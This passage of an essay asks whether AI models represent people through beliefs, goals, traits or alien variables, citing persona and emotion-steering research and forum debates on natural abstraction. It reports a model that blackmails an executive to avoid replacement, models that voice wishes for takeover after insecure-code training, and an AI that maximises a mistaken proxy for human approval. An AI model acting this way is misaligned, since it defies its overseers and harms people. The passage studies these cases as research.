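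This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a weaker one to the claim that models will represent people at the psychological level. A tendency to repeat one's last choice is a habit, so a model that predicts people from such tendencies while ignoring what they have been told is still at that level. It resembles the crude habit model of Dana, and would predict wrongly whenever instructions mattered. Centaur's accuracy doesn't show which variables it uses, just as accurate orbits didn't show which variables the transformer trained on planets used.

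### An author and its characters

Most language models learn about people from books, articles and conversations, where temperament matters at least as much as in a laboratory. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, infer from this what such training produces in a pretrained model, which has learned only to continue text. In one example, the model receives the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David faces a dilemma and writes a lukewarm reference.

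Marks and colleagues argue that a model must represent what David believes and wants in order to continue such a story well, and must represent the participants' goals, personalities and writing styles in order to continue an argument on a web forum. They therefore compare a pretrained model to an author who must model characters psychologically, and call the characters personas. A persona combines the intentional and psychological levels. David's ambition explains why he doesn't help Linda, but something about his temperament must explain why he writes a tepid letter instead of refusing or confessing.

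The second part of the proposal concerns AI assistants. After pretraining, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and reward the Assistant's better replies. According to the persona selection model, this training mostly refines one character among the many the model can already write. If so, evidence about the Assistant is also indirect evidence about how the model represents other people, because the model would use the same set of traits for both.

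Some of that evidence comes from surprising side effects of training. When researchers trained language models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give such a reply. In the notation of Bayes' rule, a reply *y* to a request *x* changes the probability of a trait *t*:

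*P*(*t* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, *t*) × *P*(*t*)

A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to insert a vulnerability into a user's program, so training a model on such replies makes malice more probable, and malice affects many other replies. This also explains why a model does not become broadly harmful when the requests in its training data explicitly ask for insecure code. A helpful character would supply the code too, so the reply is no longer evidence of malice. In another case, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

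These results are hard to explain if a model stores each behaviour separately. They fit a model that groups behaviours by the kind of person who shows them, as a trait does. It is less clear whether malice is best described as a trait or a goal, since a malicious character wants to do harm.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain what assistants do. Assistants make errors that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The proposed explanation is that the model is portraying a competent character badly, as an author who is bad at arithmetic might. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any unhuman behaviour could be explained as a bad portrayal.

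### What a model records about its user

Researchers have also looked for traits in models' activations, and the clearest evidence about people other than the assistant concerns the user. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated conversations in which the supposed users differed in age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes to read each attribute from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. A dashboard displayed the results during a conversation and let people change them, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) recount in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

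When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different attribute, the chatbot's answers shifted to suit the new kind of user. The model therefore stores information about the user in a form that affects its answers. In a study with 19 participants, seeing the display helped people to expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control.

But three of the four attributes are far from what psychologists mean by a trait, and the fourth, education, describes a person's history more than their character. All four are social categories, from which a model might infer tastes and habits by stereotype. Changing them altered the chatbot's replies to the user. To show that the model uses an attribute to predict people, researchers would also have to change it and have the model predict what the user will do or write next.

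The dashboard work also found that the probes best at reading an attribute were not the best at changing it. Bajwa and Poesio studied this gap in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model in the same family, for deception, sycophancy and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. They compared two ways of finding a direction in the activations. One trains a classifier to separate examples that have the property from examples that don't. The other takes the average activation for each group and subtracts the second from the first. The classifier was better at detecting deception and high stakes, while the difference of averages was better at steering them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. They also measured whether steering changed the model's perception and whether it changed its behaviour, and found that the two measures could give contradictory results.

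A probe that reads a trait accurately may be detecting something that merely accompanies the trait. Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data help rule out one such confound, agreement with the user. In 29 per cent of the examples labelled candid, the assistant agrees with a user who is right, and a probe that detected only agreement would get all of these wrong.

### Traits and moods of the assistant

Much more of the internal evidence concerns the assistant's own character. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, studied traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they prompted a model to answer the same questions with and without the trait, and took the difference between the average activations. Adding this vector to the activations made the model show the trait, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. When they trained models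 further on flawed data, how far the activations shifted along a vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model showed afterward.

Several findings that Marks and colleagues collect suggest that a vector of this kind already existed before developers trained the assistant. Many of them rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The vector for evil could be broken down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are also active on ordinary text about those things. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that grew stronger in versions trained into broad misbehaviour. Turning the feature up increased the misbehaviour, and turning it down reduced it. In pretraining text, the feature was active on quotations from morally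 questionable characters. In an earlier study, Templeton and colleagues found features that were active when people in the training text were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding one of these to the activations made the assistant behave in the same way.

This overlap is the best reason to count evidence about the assistant as evidence about how models represent people. The same feature responds to a sarcastic person in a novel and makes the assistant sarcastic. The evidence for the effect on the assistant is stronger because it comes from an intervention, while the response to other people's sarcasm is only a correlation. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features a model learns later, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

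Whose state a model represents matters more with emotions, because a conversation usually involves two parties who may feel differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories through the model and extracted a direction for each emotion from its activations. The directions also became active when nobody named a feeling. For example, the fear direction became more active as the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking increased.

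The researchers found that the model represented the emotion of whoever was speaking separately from that of the other party. It used the same representations whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. Representing people at the psychological level requires this kind of variable, a mood that the model can assign to one person and not another.

The behavioural experiments also concerned the assistant. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the direction for desperation raised that rate, and adding the one for calm lowered it. A representation of emotion can therefore change what the model has a character do. The result would bear more directly on Dana if the same intervention, applied to a story character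 or the user, changed the model's prediction of what that person would do without changing how the assistant behaved.

### Whether rational choice organises the rest

A defender of the intentional level can accept nearly all of this. "Wants" and "believes" are psychological terms too, and any sensible version of the view allows for moods and mistakes. Stich keeps beliefs and desires, but rejects the claim that attributing them means measuring a person against an ideal of rationality. The dispute is therefore about how a model's variables are related. In one arrangement, the model works out what would be rational given a person's beliefs and goals, and moods and biases change those inputs or adjust the result. In the other, rational choice is one influence among several, and habits and moods can lead to an action directly.

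The two arrangements can both predict that Dana will walk to the cupboard but differ in their other predictions. Suppose she is tired, has been told that the biscuits are now in the drawer, and goes to the cupboard anyway. If a model represents tiredness as making her forget the move, it should predict that she will say "the cupboard" when a guest asks where the biscuits are. If it represents tiredness as strengthening a habit, it should predict that she will say "the drawer" while walking to the cupboard. A researcher could patch in the activation for tiredness, then check both predictions and any variable for her belief. Separate research examines how language models track what people think.

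The experiments on traits and emotions are consistent with both arrangements, because a vector for desperation could make some goal more urgent or make drastic actions more likely whatever the goal. The distinction matters for inferring people's values from a model, since it affects whether a craving such as Smith's appears as something he values or as a bias that interferes with what he values.

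## The case for physical or unfamiliar variables

People describe one another in terms of tiredness, habit, belief and rational choice, so a researcher looking for these inside a model would know roughly what to look for. A model might instead predict what Dana will do from the state of her neurons, or from variables that nobody has named. These two possibilities need separate arguments, though writers who expect AI systems to think in alien terms often treat them as one. People already have concepts for physical states but not for the unnamed variables, so an objection to the first possibility may not apply to the second.

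### From "utterly alien" to a graded claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the claim most boldly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, he argued that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought that even if researchers could interpret the numbers inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they would very likely find nothing that translates well into human thinking.

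Yudkowsky argued in item 32 that learning from human writing, as GPT-3 did, does not make human concepts likely. Words are only a trace of people's thoughts, and most of the thinking behind them never gets into any dataset. A system that imitates the words has no example of that thinking to copy, so a powerful one would have to figure people out on its own.

Yudkowsky introduced the list as a set of "individual rants" and was not particularly happy with it. Two years later he gave a more careful view in a comment on Wentworth's post about their disagreement. Wentworth had guessed that they disagreed mostly about natural abstraction, the idea that many different learners arrive at the same high-level summaries. Yudkowsky replied that he expected noticeable overlap between an AI system's ontology and ours for concepts that serve purely to predict the natural world. He would not be surprised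 to find distinct thoughts about electrons in such a system. He expected less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and least for what he called reflective concepts. These included human values and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because a system with recognisable thoughts about electrons is not alien throughout. The difference may be partly one of tone. A commenter who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, recalled that he had once been fairly optimistic about matching concepts between minds, because a concept such as the carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. The later statement is more useful here because it includes a separate prediction about people. On that view, a model could share our concept of a biscuit and still have nothing like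 our concept of what Dana values.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky calls a concept reflective if its boundary depends partly on the internals of the mind that uses it. His example is "easy to understand". Whether a railway timetable is easy to understand depends on the reader's memory, patience and past reading, although most people talk as if easiness were a property of the timetable. "Electron" is not reflective, because whether something is an electron does not depend on who is asking. An AI system might draw the boundary of "easy to understand" somewhere else, or lack the concept altogether, because it may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Yudkowsky imagined a system that sorts problems by how they respond to seven kinds of method, or only by whether it can predict them at all. He added that "easy to understand" might be general enough that an AI system would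 have a matching concept after all.

Another participant in the discussion listed "appealing" as a second reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. It is less obvious why values are reflective. One answer was that much of what people value is their own experience, such as delight or the absence of pain, and that they want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the universe has a goal that involves the robot itself only if it is blue. Dana's wish for biscuits is a mixed case, because the biscuits are objects in a kitchen but the comfort she gets from them is a state she recognises by introspection.

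A commenter asked whether two people should misunderstand each other in the same way, since human brains differ too. The reply was that people share nearly the same architecture, so their reflective concepts differ much less. An AI system also has different sensors and means of acting. The problem is therefore one of degree, and Yudkowsky's argument does not establish how large a difference would be too large.

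### Pressures away from human concepts

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, from the University of Chicago's website on existential risk, gives three general reasons to expect a model's concepts to drift away from human ones. First, people could have divided up the world in many other ways, and the divisions they use reflect their needs and their brains. Second, other divisions may be more useful for a particular task. Third, the world may be very unlike the human picture of it, and if so, a model will move further from that picture as it becomes more accurate.

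The essay also considers how much computation different variables require. Working out a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics takes far more calculation than classical mechanics does, which counts against physical variables. But a new abstraction can make a hard problem easy, as often happens in mathematics, and this favours unfamiliar variables. The transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, yet its estimates of force followed a nonsensical formula. This suggests that a network does not have to be very advanced to miss the variables a physicist would choose.

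According to the essay, some concepts are likely to drift more than others. Concepts of things we perceive, such as dogs, chairs and people, are likely to stay much as they are, because the features people already use may be the best way to predict what counts as a dog. Theoretical concepts are likely to change a great deal. Physicists have replaced most of their basic concepts since the ancient Greeks, while "dog" has hardly changed. The essay also predicts many new specialised concepts, like that of a pawn, which nobody would have invented without chess.

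People are on the essay's list of perceptual concepts, but that covers only recognising a person. Nobody can see a belief or a desire, so these seem more like parts of a theory. If they are, the theory has lasted unusually long. Characters in Homer want things and fall for tricks much as people do now, whereas doctors no longer explain temperament by the four humours. This is some reason to expect that unfamiliar variables would replace traits before they replaced beliefs and goals, though two examples from human history are weak evidence about neural networks.

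One participant in the thread also argued that a powerful AI system might need concepts different from ours to make far fewer errors than people's everyday model of the world does. The system would still understand human concepts perfectly well, but as facts about how people think. In the same way, an astronomer can learn what an astrologer will say about Geminis without using star signs to predict anything else. On this view, a model might have a variable for "belief" only to predict what Dana will say about her flatmate's beliefs, and might use other variables to predict where the flatmate walks.

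### If human concepts have no translation

Wentworth does not share Yudkowsky's expectation, but he set out what he thinks would follow from it. He first assumed an extreme case in which no faithful translation of human concepts fits inside the AI system, perhaps because it would be too long in the system's internal language. Engineers could not give such a system human values, and they could not rely on it to follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words meant. Corrigibility would also fail, unless that concept is so natural that even a very alien system would have it. If the system had the goal of keeping humans around, it would use its own concept of "human", and it might replace people with something that fit this concept but required fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside the system would find only loose correlations with human concepts, and these would break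 down in new situations.

Wentworth expects all of this to get worse as systems become more powerful. In a world like that, he would consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts.

One commenter doubted the step about replacement, since the thing that best fitted an alien version of "human" might still be human in the ways that matter, as a person uploaded to a computer might be. Wentworth himself called the extreme assumption an oversimplification. If natural abstraction failed, he would expect a translation to exist but to be very long, so engineers would have to specify it very precisely. "Dana wants biscuits" is three words in English, but it would be astronomically long as a condition on the particles in her head, and it could also be long in unfamiliar variables.

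### The philosopher leaves the room

In the same discussion, Wentworth offered a toy model of how a system could be highly capable without using human concepts. The AI simulates the whole world as quantum fields, the most basic entities in current physics. The simulation includes people, and therefore their concepts, but the AI never reasons with those concepts. Anyone instructing the AI would have to do so in terms of fields. Wentworth did not expect a real system to work like this.

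Another participant thought that such an AI could easily adopt human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist can solve a school mechanics problem without considering relativity. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, asked why it would bother. To hold a conversation, it could simulate the effects of each sound it could play through its speaker and choose the one with the best result. To pass an exam, it could model the examiner as a physical system and predict which marks they would make on the paper, without considering what the questions meant.

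A commenter called dxu developed the toy model into an argument about human approval. Suppose engineers want the AI to defer to a brilliant moral philosopher. They cannot find the philosopher among the quantum fields and point to him, so they reward the AI whenever its output matches his judgement. After enough training, it matches every time. But the AI could have been predicting any of several things:

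- the philosopher's opinion, as people would understand it
- the sound waves in one part of the room where he was speaking
- the pattern of charge in the computer memory that held his works

During training these always agree. Then the philosopher goes home, and somebody overwrites the memory. The AI can still predict how the air in that part of the room vibrates, but the vibrations no longer encode any moral philosophy. According to dxu, whatever the AI learned still defines some mathematical function of the fields. A powerful system could maximise that function, and there is little reason to think the philosopher would approve of the result.

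More training of the same kind would not help. The target could be the philosopher's opinion or the sound at a certain place, and both hypotheses predict the whole training record, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them do not change. Suppose the learner halves its initial weight on a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to state it. If the opinion takes 20 bits more to state than the place, it starts with about a millionth of the place's weight, and training leaves that ratio unchanged. Described in terms of quantum fields, a place takes few bits to state and an opinion takes enormously many. For a system that already has a variable for what people think, the opinion could take fewer bits than the place. This is why dxu considers natural abstraction important. If it holds, it limits which targets a network's design and training will favour.

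### Getting words out of a simulation

The commenter who argued with dxu pointed out that a model simulating the philosopher's atoms would still have to read the next word of his book out of the simulation. It would have to do this for every author in its training data, so training would test the skill heavily. The commenter saw no reason why the philosopher's spoken opinions on morality should be harder to extract than anything else he said.

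dxu replied that nobody outside the model controls how it does this. Training penalises the model for predicting the wrong word, but not for how it finds the right one.

The objection is still a good one against the physical version. A model that turns fields into text needs variables for words, so it cannot be entirely physical. Varied data also support the objection, because no single room or computer could account for books by thousands of authors, and a target defined by one place would soon make mistakes. However, a model could convert the movements of a writer's fingers into letters without a variable for what the writer thinks. The objection is much weaker against unfamiliar variables, because a model could convert those into words too, and nobody could tell from the words which variables had produced them.

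### Learning from human books

A commenter named Keith argued against the idea of incommensurable ontologies, meaning sets of concepts that can't be translated into each other. If an AI system shared no concepts with us, he argued, it could not understand our books, so it would learn nothing about electrons from them and would have to rediscover science. That takes experiments and equipment, and even a superintelligence can speed up the process only so much. The system also could not manipulate people, since it would not know what a threat was or that we posed one. Keith thought it might be decades or centuries before such a system could stop us from unplugging it. But if a system shares enough concepts to use our science, he argued, it can probably understand our values too, although it may not care about them. Another commenter suggested that an AI with no concept of "easy to understand"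 might be bad at persuading people, because its arguments would be too complicated for them to follow.

This is a strong reply to the claim that no translation exists. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's graded claim, which allows an AI system to share our concept of an electron and still lack our concept of a value. Even so, it is hard to learn only physics from a physics textbook. Textbook authors slow down and add examples where students tend to get lost, so keeping track of what people find difficult helps a model predict the text. A model that does this comes close to having the concept "easy for a human to understand", though it may represent the concept as several narrower variables.

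The argument from books does not apply to Wentworth's quantum simulator, which already has its physics and could predict the ink on the page without understanding the writing. But that simulator, like Dennett's Martians, starts with a detailed physical state of the world, and a system that learns from text never receives one.

In 2024 some participants thought that evidence from language models had settled the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and many of the features they found looked like familiar human concepts. Wentworth considered this weak evidence, even though it favoured his side. It was not clear that the features reliably matched human concepts, and nobody had shown that they combined as human concepts do. The GPT-4 paper's first author agreed that people overrated how explainable the features were. He thought someone who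 could explain a feature should be able to predict which words would activate it and which would not, and most features failed this test. The features also captured GPT-4's activations poorly. When a reconstruction from 16 million features replaced those activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part could easily have included unfamiliar variables, since researchers find it easiest to name features they already have words for.

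### Is this just a failure to generalise?

The commenter arguing with dxu thought the story of the philosopher sounded like an ordinary machine learning problem. Models often learn something that works on their training data but fails elsewhere, so engineers test the models' predictions on data held back from training. The commenter expected that an AI that had learned the wrong target would perform worse on new data, and that the company that built it would have a strong financial reason to fix it.

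In response, dxu argued that held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data. If the philosopher was in the room for the training examples, he was also there for the test examples, and the sound waves matched his opinion in both. After he leaves, there is no new judgement to compare with the model's output, so the data that would expose the mistake are never produced.

The commenter proposed "accidental omniscience" as a better name for the problem than alien abstractions, arguing that the AI goes wrong because it knows the physical state of the room in such detail that it can use the air or the computer memory as a target. Whether a system knows that much is a separate question from whether its concepts are alien. dxu replied that omniscience was only one way the problem could arise. A model that can consider a wider range of abstractions than people do will tend to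 adopt whichever predict best, and different abstractions generalise differently. Elsewhere in the thread, a third participant found the natural abstraction hypothesis too unclear to be called true or false, and preferred to ask directly how likely AI systems are to generalise in catastrophic ways.

The commenter is right that the failure does not require strange variables. A model that represents people entirely in terms of beliefs and goals could learn to predict what the philosopher says in public instead of what he believes. Still, the kind of variable affects what engineers can do about the failure. If they suspect that a model has learned to track the air in the room, they can move the philosopher to another room, or have him write his answers down, and see whether the model still matches him. They can design these tests because they can name variables like air and computer memory.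 With unfamiliar variables, they would not know what to change between tests. The commenter's reply therefore makes the physical version much less mysterious, but the unfamiliar version remains harder to test than most failures to generalise.

### Human minds seen from outside

The most direct answer to Yudkowsky's point about reflective concepts is that a concept is reflective only for the mind whose internals it depends on. A commenter wrote that they could in principle learn to predict what an intelligent alien species found easy to understand, what it valued and what it considered ethical, without any of the machinery they use to reflect on themselves. Even if people understand others by comparing them with themselves, as Stich thought, an AI system doesn't have to. Whether Dana will understand a tax form on first reading depends on her memory, which an observer can learn about from how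 long she takes and where she makes mistakes.

This seems right, and it removes one reason to expect unfamiliar variables. A system with no experience of effort can still represent how much effort a form takes Dana, just as a doctor who has never had a migraine can learn what brings one on. But the reply does not show that a model will represent this effort as a single variable. A quantum simulator could predict every mistake Dana makes on the form without having such a variable.

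It also assumes that there is a single fact about what a person values that an outside observer could find. Another commenter disputed this with the example of a thermostat. We can say that it wants the temperature to match its setting, but that could equally mean the temperature of its sensor alone, the room, or the whole world, and nothing in the thermostat determines which. The commenter wrote that to a superintelligent AI, "we are the thermostat", and that working out our concepts is partly interpretation.

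Dana does far more than a thermostat, so her behaviour rules out far more interpretations. If she ignores the biscuits whenever there is cake, she probably wants something sweet. If she goes to the kitchen even when the cupboard is empty, she may want a break from her desk. But several descriptions could still fit her behaviour on every recorded evening, and a model might use one that divides up her motives in a way neither she nor her flatmate would recognise.

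## How capacity, data and scale affect the level

If several descriptions fit everything Dana has done, which one a model uses may depend on the resources each requires. Dennett and Wentworth think that beliefs and goals are an efficient way to predict people. Their critics doubt that efficiency matters for a system with enormous computing power. Counting the bits each description requires makes this dispute easier to examine.

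### The price of each description

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver where Dana went on each of *N* evenings. The sender first transmits a model that predicts her, then the corrections the receiver needs where the model is uncertain or wrong. The length of the whole message is

*L* = (bits to state the model) + *N* × (bits of remaining error per prediction)

Statisticians call the rule of choosing the model with the smallest total the minimum description length principle.

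The following figures are invented. A habit model of Dana takes 40 bits to state and leaves 1 bit of error per prediction, the uncertainty of a coin toss. A belief-and-goal model takes 200 bits and leaves 0.3 bits, about the uncertainty of a prediction that is wrong one evening in twenty. A physical model takes 1,000,000 bits and leaves 0.1 bits.

| Predictions | Habit model (40 + *N*) | Belief-and-goal model (200 + 0.3*N*) | Physical model (1,000,000 + 0.1*N*) |
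|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 140 | 230 | 1,000,010 |
| 1,000 | 1,040 | 500 | 1,000,100 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,040 | 3,000,200 | 2,000,000 |

The belief-and-goal model requires 160 more bits than the habit model but saves 0.7 bits per prediction, so its total is lower after about 229 predictions. The physical model requires another 999,800 bits and saves only a further 0.2 bits per prediction, so its total falls below the belief-and-goal model's after about 5 million. At one prediction an evening, the first change takes less than eight months and the second nearly 14,000 years.

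An AI system learns from many people at once, which helps some models more than others. Suppose 180 of the belief-and-goal model's 200 bits describe how beliefs and goals combine in anyone, and only 20 describe Dana, while all 40 bits of the habit model describe her. For ten people, the habit models take 400 bits and the belief-and-goal models take 380, so the belief-and-goal models are shorter even before they predict anything. The physical model could gain in the same way if most of its million bits describe human brains in general, since 10,000 people supply 5 million evenings in less than a year and a half. If those bits describe the wiring of Dana's own brain, other people's evenings do not help offset them.

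Adding a variable can also improve a small model. If a variable for tiredness takes 60 bits and cuts the belief-and-goal model's error from 0.3 to 0.2 bits per prediction, the savings equal the added bits after 600 predictions. The physical model then saves only 0.1 bits per prediction over the improved model and needs about 10 million predictions to overtake it. This favours a mixture of the intentional and psychological levels over either alone, at least for a learner with a moderate amount of data.

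Large language models train on trillions of words, so 10 million predictions would not be an obstacle. On these figures, a big enough model would end up at the mechanistic level, as the critics suspect, provided that the data contain the information a physical model needs.

### What the data leave out

Suppose the data contain no information about Dana's neurons beyond what her beliefs and goals already capture. A physical model then cannot determine the neurons' states, and as with Wentworth's gas, more computing power does not help. Its error cannot fall below 0.3 bits, so its total length is 1,000,000 + 0.3*N* bits, which is 999,800 more than the belief-and-goal model's for any *N*.

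This limit constrains unfamiliar variables much less, because they can be built from anything in the data. Suppose a model based on a mixture of word choices and reply times takes 5,000 bits to state and leaves 0.2 bits of error per prediction. It would overtake the plain belief-and-goal model after 48,000 predictions. It would never overtake the version with a tiredness variable, which has the same error but takes only 260 bits to state. More data therefore favour unfamiliar variables only where human concepts miss a regularity or need more bits to express it.

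Text contains almost no direct information about people's neurons, but a great deal about their beliefs and goals, because people write about them. A novelist might write that Dana thought the biscuits were in the cupboard, or someone might text a friend that they want a biscuit. A model of text has to predict sentences like these as well as descriptions of what people do. It would therefore need some representation of belief even if belief were a poor guide to behaviour, though that representation might cover only how people talk about beliefs.

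Video shows posture, gaze and hesitation, which written stories often omit, but it rarely states the reasons for people's behaviour. Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, point out that a three-dimensional model of a flat can encode where the kitchen is without encoding who believes the medicine is there. A video model could still infer such beliefs from behaviour, for example when someone searches in the wrong place. *AffectWorld* (2026) tests whether video models can predict behaviour driven by emotion. LTX-Video's scores fell by 17.9 and 9.5 per cent in group scenes, where the model had trouble keeping the scene consistent and matching people's behaviour to their emotions. Weak image generation or a poor grasp of emotion could cause such failures.

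Brain recordings are the most obvious way to lift the limit. If a recording showed that Dana's attention was about to lapse, a physical model could correctly predict what she does on evenings when a prediction from her beliefs would be wrong. But current recordings capture far less than the complete physical state that Dennett's Martians had. Brain scanners average over very large numbers of neurons, and electrodes reach only a few. If a recording lowered the physical model's error only from 0.3 to 0.25, the model would need about 20 million predictions to overtake the plain belief-and-goal model. A more likely use for such data is adding an attention variable to a psychological model.

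### The cost of running a model

A model can be short to state and still take enormous computation to use. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, but applying it to trillions of cells is still a huge computation. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of the shortest description, is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, regardless of how long that program takes to run.

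*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It excludes whatever looks random to that learner. For example, a pseudorandom number generator may be a few lines of code, but a learner that cannot work out its starting value can only guess the next number. The proposal treats chaotic systems the same way. Much of what happens among Dana's neurons might therefore count as noise for a limited learner, even if the laws behind it are simple.

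*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) uses an example from Douglas Hofstadter that shows how much computation a high-level description can save. Hofstadter imagined a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, one particular domino elsewhere never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this only by following every chain of falls. A model that represents what the machine computes needs only to check whether 641 is prime, which takes nine divisions, but its prediction can fail if a domino sticks. Gupta and Pruthi use the example to argue that tracking physical states is not the same as understanding.

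The earlier sum can include computation as a penalty in bits for each prediction. If the penalty for running the physical model is 0.25 bits, its total is 1,000,000 + 0.35*N*, which is never lower than the belief-and-goal model's total, even with perfect data. If computing becomes cheaper and the penalty falls to 0.05 bits, the physical model has the lower total after about 6.7 million predictions. So more computing power can change which level is best, but only when the data contain the detail that the extra computation would use.

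A transformer performs the same number of steps for each word it reads or writes, so it can't run a long simulation of a brain between one word and the next. It can spread a calculation over many words of written reasoning, but those words mostly express human concepts.

### Why training may miss the shortest description

Standard training penalises a network for its errors, but does not minimise the total description length. The number of weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, is fixed from the start, so the network gets no direct reward for replacing a clumsy set of rules with one short law, although some training methods favour simpler solutions.

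Gradient descent, the usual training method, also works in small steps, each adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the current error. A rule that predicts Dana from her habits starts to help immediately. A variable for her beliefs helps much less until the network also has a variable for her goal and a way to combine the two. By then the habit rule may already predict most evenings, so there is little error left to push training toward a better model.

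The study of planetary orbits by Vafa and colleagues shows that a model can predict orbits accurately without learning the underlying law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system, yet its force predictions implied nonsensical laws. In one sample, the best-fitting formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which does not include distance.

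They also tested the network more generally by training it on 100 small artificial datasets in which every answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, velocities and relative positions. A network that represented orbits in those variables should have extended each function correctly to new orbits, but this one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

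No network could have worked out the full force in the force test from the planets' paths. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, and heavy and light planets fall towards the sun in nearly the same way, so a planet's path contained almost no information about its own mass. But the paths did show how the sun's pull weakens with distance, and the network's formulas missed that too.

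Liu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialised code, so the network started with no information about which bins were adjacent. After training, a linear readout recovered the positions with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Using fewer bins greatly improved the network's map of positions, while making the codes longer barely helped. Even with exact coordinates, networks given a long history tended to represent ellipses rather than forces. Scale therefore mattered less than how the researchers presented the data and how much history they supplied.

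An experiment with Othello suggests more specifically what predictors of people might represent. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of the game, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to determine the legal next moves, and to group together different boards that allowed the same moves.

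A model that predicts Dana could make the same kind of saving. Suppose she wants biscuits and thinks they are in the cupboard, or wants tea and thinks the tea is there. She opens the cupboard in both cases. A model that had to predict only her next movement could store both as one state, "about to open the cupboard", without representing her belief and goal separately. It then couldn't predict what she does when someone tells her that the biscuits have moved. Richer data make this merging less likely. If the model also has to predict what Dana says when she finds the cupboard empty, it needs to distinguish the two cases.

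The orbit study gives reason to doubt that a model that predicts accurately has learned sensible variables, even when a simple law produced all the data. It doesn't show that language models lack variables for people's beliefs and goals, because orbits are a narrow test, and text about people is far more varied and states many of the relevant variables outright.

### Do different models converge?

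Although the variables depend so much on the set-up, models built in different ways may still come to represent the world similarly. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text.

The evidence came from passing photographs through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then checking whether the two models place the same items close together. A global measure compares the whole pattern of similarities among items. A local measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Both kinds of score rose with the models' capability.

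*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways that size alone can raise similarity scores between models. Wider networks represent each item with more numbers, which increases chance similarity on global measures. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 30-layer models have 900 such pairs, so the best score will be high even if the models have nothing in common.

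To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which photograph, recalculated the best score each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned photographs. The correction lowered the correlation between the main global measure of similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with vision models about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

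*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the global trend because it calibrates a maximum over layers, which would leave global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but acknowledges that the measures are inconsistent. The evidence for agreement on neighbours has held up best.

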